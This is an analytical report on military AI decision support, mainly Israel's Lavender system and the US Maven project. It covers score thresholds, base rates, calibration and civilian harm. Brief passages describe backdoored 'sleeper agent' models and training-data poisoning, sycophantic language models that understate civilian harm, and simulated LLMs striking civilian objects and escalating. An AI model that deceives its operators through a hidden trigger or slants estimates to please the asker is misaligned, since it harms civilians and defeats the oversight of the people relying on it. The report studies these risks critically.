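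The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of an Israeli military AI centre gave in 2023. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer described finding "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranking the results and choosing a threshold. The officer did not name Lavender, so the lecture shows only that the military had a tool of this type. But three people familiar with the systems separately described Lavender's scores to The Washington Post, and a database can store scores. It is fairly safe to conclude that Lavender scored people, although how officers used the scores is much more contested.

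### Five choices before the commander looks

Arrangements differ between armies, but the choices that shape a system like Lavender usually fall to the following people.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Can the commander see it? | Can the commander change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data to collect | Collection managers and intelligence chiefs | Partly, by asking | Yes, but slowly |
| How to label the examples | Data scientists, and analysts who supply known cases | The label, but rarely its definition | Only if developers retrain the model |
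| What the model optimises | Model developers, in the military or at a vendor | Almost never | Only if developers retrain or replace the model |
| Where the score cut-off lies | Engineers set a default and staff officers adjust it | Only if somebody reports it | Yes, within minutes |
| What the screen displays | The vendor's designers, and staff officers who write briefings | What is there, but not what is missing | Partly, by asking for more |

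A model can only find patterns in data that somebody has gathered. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, discuss their research on Lavender in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Rehak lists phone locations, payments, video surveillance and family relations among the data that Israel holds on Gaza. Phones are easy to track, so the way people use them became evidence about those people. According to The Washington Post, frequently changing phone numbers and addresses could raise a person's score. Fighters do this to avoid detection, but families also do it after fleeing their homes and losing their belongings.

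Rehak says that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, which is used when analysts have some confirmed examples of what they are looking for but no reliable examples of the opposite. The model learns what the confirmed militants have in common and scores everyone else by their similarity to them. In the standard version, the chance that a person with given data appears on the confirmed list equals *c* × *p*, where *p* is the chance that the person is a militant and *c* is the share of all militants who are on the list. This holds only if the list is a fair sample of militants and contains nobody else.

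Both conditions are open to doubt. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Rescue workers also make many calls at odd hours to people near explosions. A model trained with them among its examples gives high scores to people who behave like them, and an officer cannot tell from a high score that this has happened.

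Labels can also be wrong because the people who created them failed to imagine some cases. Anna Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), gives the example of software that identifies threats from the way people walk. Its developers need an idea of how civilians walk, and someone with a disability or a walking aid may not fit that idea.

Training adjusts a model until it does well on some measure, and developers choose the measure. They can treat a missed fighter and a wrongly flagged civilian as equally bad, or treat one as ten times worse than the other. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows what Lavender's developers chose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that if developers accidentally reward confirmations, a system might learn to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm. A former Israeli official told The Washington Post that the idea behind the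 new targeting process was to train AI to imitate a targeting officer's work. A model trained that way learns which targets officers tend to approve, so if they habitually approve weak cases, it learns to do the same.

### From 200 names to 900

The cut-off is the easiest of the five choices to change and perhaps the easiest to overlook. Suppose a model scores every man in a city. On Monday the cut-off is 90, and 200 men score above it. On Tuesday the staff has run out of targets, so an officer lowers the cut-off to 75, and the list grows to 900 men.

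The approval step is the same on both days. Three officers open each file, confirm that it describes an adult man with a score above the cut-off, and sign. All 900 names on Tuesday's list pass. The officers have 30 working hours a day between them, which allows nine minutes per name on Monday and two on Tuesday.

| | Cut-off at 90 | Cut-off at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 200 | 900 |
| Actual fighters | 180 | 600 |
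| Men listed by mistake | 20 | 300 |
| Share of the list that is right | 90% | 67% |

The new list is four and a half times as long and contains fifteen times as many mistakes. The numbers of actual fighters are invented, but the rise in the share of mistakes is realistic, because the 700 added men look less like known fighters than the men already on the list. The commander receives a document with the same title, format and signatures as the day before.

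A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. gave a very similar account. On days without enough high-scoring targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted at the staff to bring more targets. When the staff defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began proposing police officers and civil defence personnel as targets. Published accounts do not establish who authorised each change.

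Pressure for more targets came from the prime minister, according to an Israeli newspaper's account cited by Ben Daniel (2026) in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. At a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, Benjamin Netanyahu was told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and he asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel, who regards the war as a genocide, argues that AI helped close that gap. Whether or not one accepts his whole argument, lowering a cut-off meets a demand for more targets by changing who counts as a fighter.

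It also affects how to interpret the best-known accuracy figure for Lavender. Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand, found 90 percent of them correct, and received approval to use the lists without further investigation. If officers later set the cut-off lower than it was during the check, as in the invented city, the 90 percent figure does not cover the added names. The staff were also checking for "affiliation with Hamas", a looser standard than membership of its armed wing.

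### What a green light leaves out

Before a strike, officers also needed an estimate of how many civilians were in the building. A soldier told The Washington Post how his unit made these estimates for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were in the district, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light, which was enough to send the case to a commander.

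A green building that housed 80 people before the war could therefore still have 20 people in it. The formula also missed people whose phones had died and children without phones. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) found that officers generally assumed a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood, although people in wartime often crowd together. In June 2025, +972 Magazine reported that the army was still declaring areas "green" with an algorithm it knew was inaccurate.

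Commanders could have asked for the estimated number of people instead of a colour, but they would first have had to suspect that the colour left something out, and traffic-light ratings are meant to be read without much thought. Senior commanders also received reports that did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official told The Washington Post that even the people who wrote the reports may not have known.

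### Twenty seconds or five hours?

The most quoted claim about Lavender is that officers spent 20 seconds on each target. It comes from B., who told Abraham that he checked dozens of junior suspects a day this way, only to confirm that each was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check could not detect a civilian man listed by mistake. B. said that the most common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the army then bombed that person at home with his family. The review also included a later estimate of civilian harm, but B. spent only the 20 seconds on whether the man was a fighter.

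The IDF answered that an analyst must independently verify every target. By its account, an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's conclusion, and an operational commander decides separately whether to strike.

Later reporting partly revised the first account. The Washington Post found that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war, the military cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to support a prediction from Lavender from two to one. One source thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but that the problem was that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work".

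Kingsley drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, at least eight of whom said that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm a suspect as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

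The written rules and the soldiers' accounts could both be accurate, because the rules describe what should happen. The claim about superiors is weaker, because they could not overrule an analyst for relying on Lavender alone unless they knew about it, and at senior levels the reports did not show which findings were algorithmic. So the evidence supports neither an average review time of 20 seconds nor the orderly process the IDF describes. Review was probably thorough in some units and almost nonexistent in others, especially early in the war.

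It is also unclear how long the worst period lasted, because the accounts of Abraham's sources are hard to reconcile. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two. Others said that approval to rely on Lavender only came after two weeks, and that everyone it marked went into the tracking systems some weeks after that.

### What is new about this?

Staff filtered what commanders saw long before they had software, and Israel's generals did not lose control to engineers in Gaza. Kingsley reports that on the first day of the war, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. That decision, made by people rather than an algorithm, probably did more to raise the death toll than any error in Lavender's scores. An argument that AI changes who has the power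 to interpret evidence therefore has to rest on something other than generals losing control.

The better argument is that analysts who rely on one model make the same mistakes. In earlier wars, an Israeli officer had to build a file on each person, with evidence of the person's rank, address and hours at home, and different officers made different mistakes. If two analysts work independently and each is wrong about one case in ten, both will be wrong about the same case only about once in a hundred. If both accept the output of one model with the same error rate, they will both be wrong in one case in ten, and the commander learns nothing from their agreement. A flaw such as the one with borrowed phones also affects the whole population at once, in every unit that uses the list.

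Human analysts are not fully independent of one another. They attend the same courses and read the same databases, and at Minab several reviews failed to correct one wrong entry. Relying on a single model makes this weakness worse and removes the chance that a colleague with different habits will notice an error.

Private suppliers are a newer influence on how evidence is read, but Gaza is a poor example because Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, considered hiring a company such as Palantir and decided to build its own tools. A Guardian report relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes reservists with experience at Google, Meta and Microsoft working on the unit's models. Google said that this work was not connected to the company. Suppliers have more influence in the United States because Maven runs on commercial language models whose training the Pentagon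 did not control. The disputes over contract terms show how much a supplier's decisions can matter, and when one supplier changes its model, the change can affect many headquarters at once. In the Lieber Institute's article, Greipl worries that companies with a profit motive are marketing these systems as objective.

The loss of dissent may matter most, though it is the hardest to measure. The Washington Post reported that under Yossi Sariel, who took over in 2021, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI and disbanded groups that did not work on data mining. The software had trouble with the kind of language those specialists understood. Hamas members used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the system could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit.

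The unit also used to have what veterans called a "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could go over their bosses' heads to senior commanders. Before the attack of 7 October 2023, an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Two former senior leaders blame this partly on the emphasis on technology. They may be right, but they are critics explaining a disaster after the fact, and people ignored analysts before AI. The unit's leaders chose to dismiss linguists because they believed the software could replace them, not because Gospel or Lavender forced them to. Sariel had predicted in a book that technology could replace 80 percent of foreign-language specialists among analysts within five years.

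### Is software easier to audit than people?

Some of the officers who used Lavender preferred it to human judgment. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point, because spreading judgment over hundreds of grieving and angry people protects nobody if they all share the same bias.

Unlike with a human staff, an auditor can also run the same case through software twice, changing one fact, such as the age of a phone record, to see whether the score changes. A cut-off is a number, so a system can record who changed it from 90 to 75 and when. There is no such record if ten analysts each become slightly less strict during a bad week, and they may not realize it themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs and readable reasoning traces for this purpose. Annett would go further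 by building legal and policy limits into objectives, thresholds and screens, which would let commanders exercise authority through some of the five choices.

The Israeli record suggests that errors found in audits can go uncorrected. Internal checks found that some Arabic-language tools misinterpreted important slang, and that one was less accurate than a human officer. Kingsley reports that from November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned that the phone-based estimates of civilian presence were badly wrong, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. Little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. The Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed after strikes, so officers had almost nothing to compare the estimates with.

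Better auditing is possible, and it would be a mistake to give up that possibility by going back to paper files. But it depends on somebody keeping the logs, comparing them with what happened on the ground and having the authority to stop using a tool that fails. Outsiders cannot yet do any of this for Lavender. In its account, the IDF describes in detail who must approve a target but does not mention scores or a cut-off.

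## How reliable are the assessments?

Suppose a system reports with 90 percent confidence that a missile launcher is standing behind a cold store. The model may have mistaken a refrigerated lorry for a launcher. It may have interpreted the picture correctly, but the picture may be a month old or the launcher may be a plywood dummy. The confidence figure may also be wrong, for example if only half of the vehicles scored at 90 percent turn out to be launchers.

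These problems need different remedies. More training can reduce misreadings, but it can't correct for an old photograph, and neither a better model nor a newer photograph guarantees a reliable confidence figure. Published accuracy figures mostly concern misreading and do not cover outdated intelligence, which was the error at Minab.

### Sixty percent against 84

The best-known figures for Maven's object recognition come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

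Earlier versions of Maven were less accurate. More than half of its early detections in the field were wrong, according to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. In unfamiliar terrain, the first generation of models had an accuracy below 30 percent and at times below 10 percent, according to Manson's figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept.

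These figures are out of date. Computer vision has improved a good deal since 2024, and Maven's current models probably perform better. More recent public descriptions are less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, writes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the system can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy", which could mean 85 percent or 99 percent. MeriTalk reports that the agency has also begun to accredit imagery models against common criteria for accuracy, reliability and security. Results from that scheme would be the natural replacement for the 2024 figures.

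In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, calls computer vision mature and blames slow adoption on institutions, including analysts who treat software as merely advisory "even when models outperform human-only workflows". Much of the supporting evidence comes from commercial uses, such as logistics and agriculture. A company that miscounts lorries can correct the error later, so commercial success is only weak evidence that the technology is reliable enough for targeting.

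Pierson's case is stronger when the task is to search for objects. If analysts recognised 84 percent of the objects they looked at but had time for only a tenth of the images, they would find about 8 percent of the objects. Software that recognised 60 percent and looked at every image would find 60 percent. A force that wants to know where to look next should therefore use the software, even with the 2024 error rates.

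Choosing what to strike depends on the share of alerts that are right, which "correct 60 percent of the time" does not specify. A system described that way could miss four launchers in ten and never flag a lorry, or it could find every launcher but also flag hundreds of lorries, putting people near them at risk.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how rare real targets are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are real targets, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles. It flags 90 targets and 495 other vehicles, so about 15 percent of its 585 alerts are correct.

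The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

share of alerts that are correct = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of all objects that are targets, *s* is the share of targets that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. In the example, this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. The same detector does very differently in other places:

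| Base rate | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

At a base rate of 1 in 100, a detector that caught every target would raise the share of correct alerts only from 15 to 17 percent. If developers instead cut false alarms from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the share would rise to about 65 percent. The false alarm rate therefore matters more to a buyer than the share of launchers the product finds, and a buyer who asks a vendor only about the latter will miss it.

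A second check can also greatly increase the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a reviewer looks at all 585 alerts and makes errors at the same rates as the detector but independently of it. The reviewer will keep 81 of the real targets and about 25 of the false ones, so 77 percent of the remaining alerts will be correct. However, the review also raises the number of missed targets to 19 of the original 100. If the reviewer accepts all the detector's labels, the share of correct alerts stays at 15 percent.

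Some military planners make an informal version of this argument about a war in the Pacific. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Manson describes a proposed zone of sea that commercial ships would have had time to leave. Planners would assume that nearly every ship still there was hostile, and would accept algorithms that could detect a ship without identifying it. The base rate of hostile ships in such a zone might be high if fishing boats had heard the warning to leave. In a city, hardly any vehicles are military, so a detector with the same error rates would mostly flag civilian vehicles.

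### When 90 percent means 25

In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental targeting AI that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its stated confidence was 90 percent. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One. He blamed the people who chose the training data, not the algorithm.

Testers can check calibration by counting. They collect all the outputs with a score of around 90 percent, find out what each object really was, and see whether about nine in ten were right. Then they do the same at 80, 70 and so on. If the scores don't match the measured accuracy, developers can often correct them without retraining the model, by replacing each raw score with the accuracy measured at that level. The check depends on knowing what the objects really were, which is easy to find out on a training range and much harder behind enemy lines.

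A calibrated score can also become inaccurate when the system is used in a new place. In the table above, two-thirds of alerts are correct where 1 vehicle in 10 is a target, so developers who tested the detector there could accurately label each alert "67%". If the army then takes the detector to a province where 1 vehicle in 100 is a target, the screen will still show 67%, but only 15% of the alerts will be correct. This happens even though the software is unchanged and reads images as well as before. Staff could correct for it if they knew what share of local vehicles are targets, but they often send the drone to find that out.

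Pierson, who is impatient for wider use, concedes that there is "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores" in operations. Somebody has to decide what an officer should do with a score of 83 percent, and whether striking a barracks should require a lower score than striking a building in a residential street. Even accurate scores imply many mistakes at the current pace of war. If a force struck 1,000 targets, each with a true 95 percent chance of matching its description, about 50 of the descriptions would be wrong.

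### Snow, camouflage and decoys

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American staff in Europe found that Maven's models were not ready for snow or tanks. The US military had spent years filming deserts and insurgents. Manson says the targeting cell gathered more satellite imagery, asked its contractors for better algorithms and had models retrained overnight on pictures of the long Russian column outside Kyiv. By May, according to Kraus, an American corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its record day.

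The episode shows how badly a model can perform in conditions it wasn't trained for and how quickly a determined team can improve it. The counts don't measure accuracy, because they don't record how many of the points turned out to be Russian equipment. The retraining also depended on an unusually good supply of examples, since a column of armoured vehicles on an open road is easy to photograph and label.

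Target recognition has been harder in other conditions. Manson reports that the Pentagon tried to adapt Maven's algorithms so that drones could recognise Chinese warships by themselves. The algorithms were trained on large amounts of data from the region and could sometimes recognise a destroyer. Manson concludes that automatic target recognition has not worked well on these drones, partly because algorithms arrived late and were difficult to fit to many kinds of aircraft.

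An accurate model can also become less accurate over time, which engineers call drift. This usually happens because conditions change while the model stays the same, for instance when an enemy fits new armour to its tanks. Pierson points out that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, whereas a targeting officer may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and such fine distinctions go out of date fastest. Secrecy makes the problem worse, since developers often aren't allowed to see the classified images they need for retraining. The Pentagon's approval process also tends to keep the approved version of a model in use without updates.

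Enemies make automatic targeting less reliable by camouflaging their forces. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it suits large offensives against targets in the open. Iran's fixed bases were probably more exposed than targets in Ukrainian tree lines, so a good record in Iran would be weak evidence of how well automatic targeting would work against an army that hides well.

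Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, while decoys cause false alarms. Decoys are the bigger problem because the model may be working properly. If an inflatable launcher looks real from above, the model labels it "launcher" with high confidence, and that confidence may even have been well calibrated in tests that included no decoys. More images of the same kind won't help much, so staff need different evidence, such as heat, radio signals or tracks in the mud.

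Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe attacks on the software itself. An adversary could feed a system false sensor data during an operation, or corrupt the training data months earlier so that the model learns something subtly wrong. The most worrying possibility is a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators' interests when a certain trigger appears. Researchers have produced such failures in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not report one in a fielded military system. Even so, the possibility makes good test scores less reassuring, because a sleeper agent would pass the tests.

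They also describe a less sinister failure, in which a model learns a sensible goal too narrowly. If developers reward a system for advice that follows existing doctrine, it may do well in exercises but badly against guerrillas, who avoid the kind of fighting that doctrine was written for.

### What language models get wrong

Language models have the same problems with unfamiliar conditions and false inputs, plus several of their own. They can invent a convoy, a date or a source, and the false sentence reads as smoothly as the true ones around it. When a vision model misidentifies an object, an analyst can look at the part of the image it marked. A language model's claim may have no image to check against, so the reader has to go back to the original reports to see whether they mention the convoy.

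Language models also tend to agree with the person asking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that understates civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. The wording of a question may be enough to elicit agreement. A model may answer "Confirm that the building is still in military use" differently from "What is the building used for now?" An analyst could ask both and treat conflicting answers as a sign that the model has little evidence.

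Language models can give different answers to the same question because most of them choose each word partly at random from a set of likely ones. Two officers who ask the same thing an hour apart may therefore get different summaries. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but small changes in wording or in the order of the documents may still alter the result. Manson mentions the common precaution of asking a model to check its own answer before showing it to anyone. This catches some mistakes but is less useful against errors that come from the model's training, since the same training shapes the check.

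Models that recommend actions are also hard to assess, because no answer key exists for what a commander should do. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tried to measure legal and moral risk instead. Three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, acted for countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions, choosing actions over a series of turns. Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian objects and on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the military. He also scored each model's tolerance for civilian casualties, based on a military planning measure called the non-combatant casualty value.

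All three models attacked civilian objects, which international humanitarian law forbids, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and a casualty score of 28.4, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 strikes and a score of 17.6. Across the simulations, the average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These models are old by the standards of December 2026, and Drinkall tested the public versions, without the adjustments that a military supplier might make. Drinkall states that the results do not predict how adapted systems would behave. The rise in later turns is also hard to interpret, since a longer crisis may leave anyone with worse options. Human officers might escalate too, so it would help to have them play the same scenarios.

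The difference between the models is the more useful finding. One model chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as another in the same exercise, so a military's choice of supplier also affects how much civilian harm its AI will recommend, even if nobody discusses it. Militaries already face this choice. Scale AI built Defense Llama, a military planning model, on Meta's Llama 3, and a Pentagon project called Thunderforge uses language models to draft operations plans and compare courses of action. When Maven moved off Claude, the Pentagon's technology chief spoke of user preference and speed. How each replacement treats civilian objects deserves at least as much attention.

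Simulated nuclear crises have produced similar results. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which leading models showed a "pronounced escalation bias" when time was short, and Manson says that several studies found a tendency towards escalation. Playing a head of state is very different from summarising reports for a staff, so these results offer little evidence about whether a summary is accurate. They matter more for systems that rank courses of action, especially since a staff is most likely to rely on those systems when it has the least time.

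### A farm worker's drive home

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm labourer called Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound and that human observers missed the vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack.

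The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

Maven performed well that night by the measure used for the 60 and 84 percent figures, because it detected a vehicle that people had missed. The fatal mistake was in deciding what the vehicle was doing there, which object-recognition scores do not measure. The public account does not explain how the commander reached this decision, or whether the commander knew that an algorithm had detected the vehicle. An officer might well assume that any car approaching a raid on the world's most wanted man was hostile, but this one was late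 traffic on a village road.

Kraus describes another raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. The Maven team had reason to find this promising. The same ability found Barakat's car, and whether it saves lives or leads to deaths depends on what people conclude about whoever it finds.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One incident cannot show whether AI has raised or lowered civilian harm overall. Shabibi tried to get closer to an answer with Airwars' records from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, so it should have suited the software better than most places. The method was a simple comparison of the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

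| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row divides deaths by strikes, which helps separate the effect of more strikes from that of a higher toll per strike. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. So the larger number of strikes, whatever the reason for it, explains roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike explains roughly 19.

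The change in the share of harmful strikes may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of this size would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Several other changes could also explain the rise. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules covered the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, and could account for both more strikes and more deaths per strike. Lower-ranking commanders could also now approve attacks, and the military used private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges these changes.

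Another problem is that Maven may have done very little at first. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and only gradually came to accept it with a contractor's help. So for part of the two years after December 2017, Maven was in the country but didn't affect any strikes. An analyst who knew when operators began to rely on it could make a much better comparison.

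According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the people doing the counting may have changed partway through the later period. The same archived page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, but the deaths in Shabibi's two periods alone add up to 104. The most likely reason is that the page counts only declared or likely US actions, while the study covers all alleged strikes. Including all alleged strikes is defensible, but other forces may have caused some of the 79 deaths.

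The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it did. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that these records contain no evidence of AI reducing harm or making targeting more accurate. Civilian deaths might have risen further without Maven, but showing that would require other evidence.

### The case for greater precision

Supporters of military AI have mostly offered arguments and examples. In reply to Airwars and The Intercept, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". One member of the Maven team argued that the ten civilians killed by a US drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the project had not been delayed, and he blamed the delays on Google's resistance. Another, who had witnessed an American attack on friendly forces in 2011, told Manson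 that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot".

Either of them could be right about his own case. Software can detect a child at the edge of the frame while a tired crew watches the car, and it is not affected by fear. But it is easy to imagine that a model would have prevented a past disaster. At Barisha, where a model was actually in use, it led the military to a car that people had overlooked. A Google engineer who opposed the company's contract told Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is too harsh, because it is plain how AI could save lives, but agrees that the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

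The firmest figures in Maven's favour measure output. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to CSIS. CSIS also credits Maven with a tenfold rise in the number of targets that US forces could strike in a day. Higher output can cancel out a gain in precision. If AI halved the share of strikes that kill civilians but commanders struck ten times as many targets, five times as many strikes would kill civilians.

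A fair test would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, under the same rules and against similar targets. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. In February 2024 an American missile killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, outside his home in al-Qaim, Iraq. US forces made 85 attacks that night, and Central Command's chief technology officer later said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. The military acknowledged that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake.

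Journalists then asked whether AI had helped to select that strike. Although Central Command had investigated and admitted the death, it answered that it had "no way of knowing", according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), which reports on a joint investigation with Airwars. It added that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm.

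## Can users see what an assessment rests on?

Central Command could not tell journalists whether AI had helped to select the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Its staff may never have recorded which detections came from software, or the command may have a record that it doesn't want to discuss. These are problems of record-keeping and disclosure, and have little to do with the mathematics inside a neural network, which is what people usually mean when they call AI a black box.

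"Transparency" is used loosely in this debate, and the policy paper *Through a Glass, Darkly* lists explainability, predictability and reliability among its meanings. For a commander who has to approve a strike, it is more practical to ask what prevents them from seeing the evidence. The obstacle may be a model nobody can interpret, a chain of sources nobody recorded, or a rule that keeps the record secret.

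### Unreadable models, lost sources and secrets

A vision model uses millions of numbers, set during training, to label a picture. Its developers can inspect every number and still be unable to say why the model labelled a lorry as a launcher. A report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that machine learning makes it harder for users to understand how, and on what basis, a decision support system reaches its analyses. The Pentagon has worked on this problem for a decade. Its research agency, DARPA, began a programme in 2016 to build "glass box" systems that people could understand, according to *Managing Expectations*, a paper from the Indian think tank ORF.

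Lost provenance would be a problem even if every model were readable. In the invented cold store example, "naval storage" began as a dated database entry. The date could disappear before the description reached the commander if fusion software copied the description onto a map and a language model then repeated it in a summary. People can lose a date when copying by hand too, but software makes the problem worse because it combines more sources in more steps, and the result looks equally current however old the sources are. The analyst's unseen note about the Minab school is a related case, since it was not linked to the entry that planners read.

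When the basis for an assessment is secret, a record exists but some users can't see it. A targeting officer may lack the clearance for an intercepted call, or a military lawyer may see a summary and not the file. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination of opaque AI and secret programmes a "double black box". Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book of that name, describes its main question as how to hold the executive branch accountable for using AI in national security. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* adds that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials. The public usually learns least. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, reported for the Associated Press that the full story of the Minab strike was still unknown four months later.

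Deeks's phrase does not cover lost provenance. A legislator with full clearance and a perfectly readable model could still find that nobody had kept the date of a database entry.

| Remedy | Unreadable model | Lost provenance | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, feature weights and similar explanations | Helps partly | No help | No help |
| Sources and dates attached to each claim | No help | Helps | No help |
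| Logs of what the software displayed | No help | Helps partly | Helps only if outsiders may read them |
| Clearances for lawyers and legislators | No help | No help | Helps those people |
| Publication of an inquiry | No help | Helps as far as investigators can reconstruct the chain | Helps |

### What explanations contain

The usual explanation of a vision model's output is a heatmap laid over the picture. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made theirs by blacking out a square of 20 by 20 pixels, running the model again and recording how far its score for the original answer moved. They then shifted the square by 10 pixels and repeated the process until they had covered the picture. For each position,

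importance = |original score − score with the square blacked out|

Areas are brightest where covering them changed the score most. Because the formula drops the sign of the change, a bright patch may have counted for or against the answer. The researchers also rescaled every map to make its brightest point 1, so a patch that moved the score by 0.02 on one map can look as bright as a patch that moved it by 0.6 on another. An analyst looking at the cold store might learn that the tarpaulin mattered, but not whether a tarpaulin is good evidence of a launcher.

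Feature weights suit models that work from lists of facts, such as a person's phone use or a site's history. One common method, LIME, changes the inputs slightly many times and fits a simple formula to the model's answers near the case in question. Another, SHAP, takes the gap between this case's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs:

score = average score + sum of the weights

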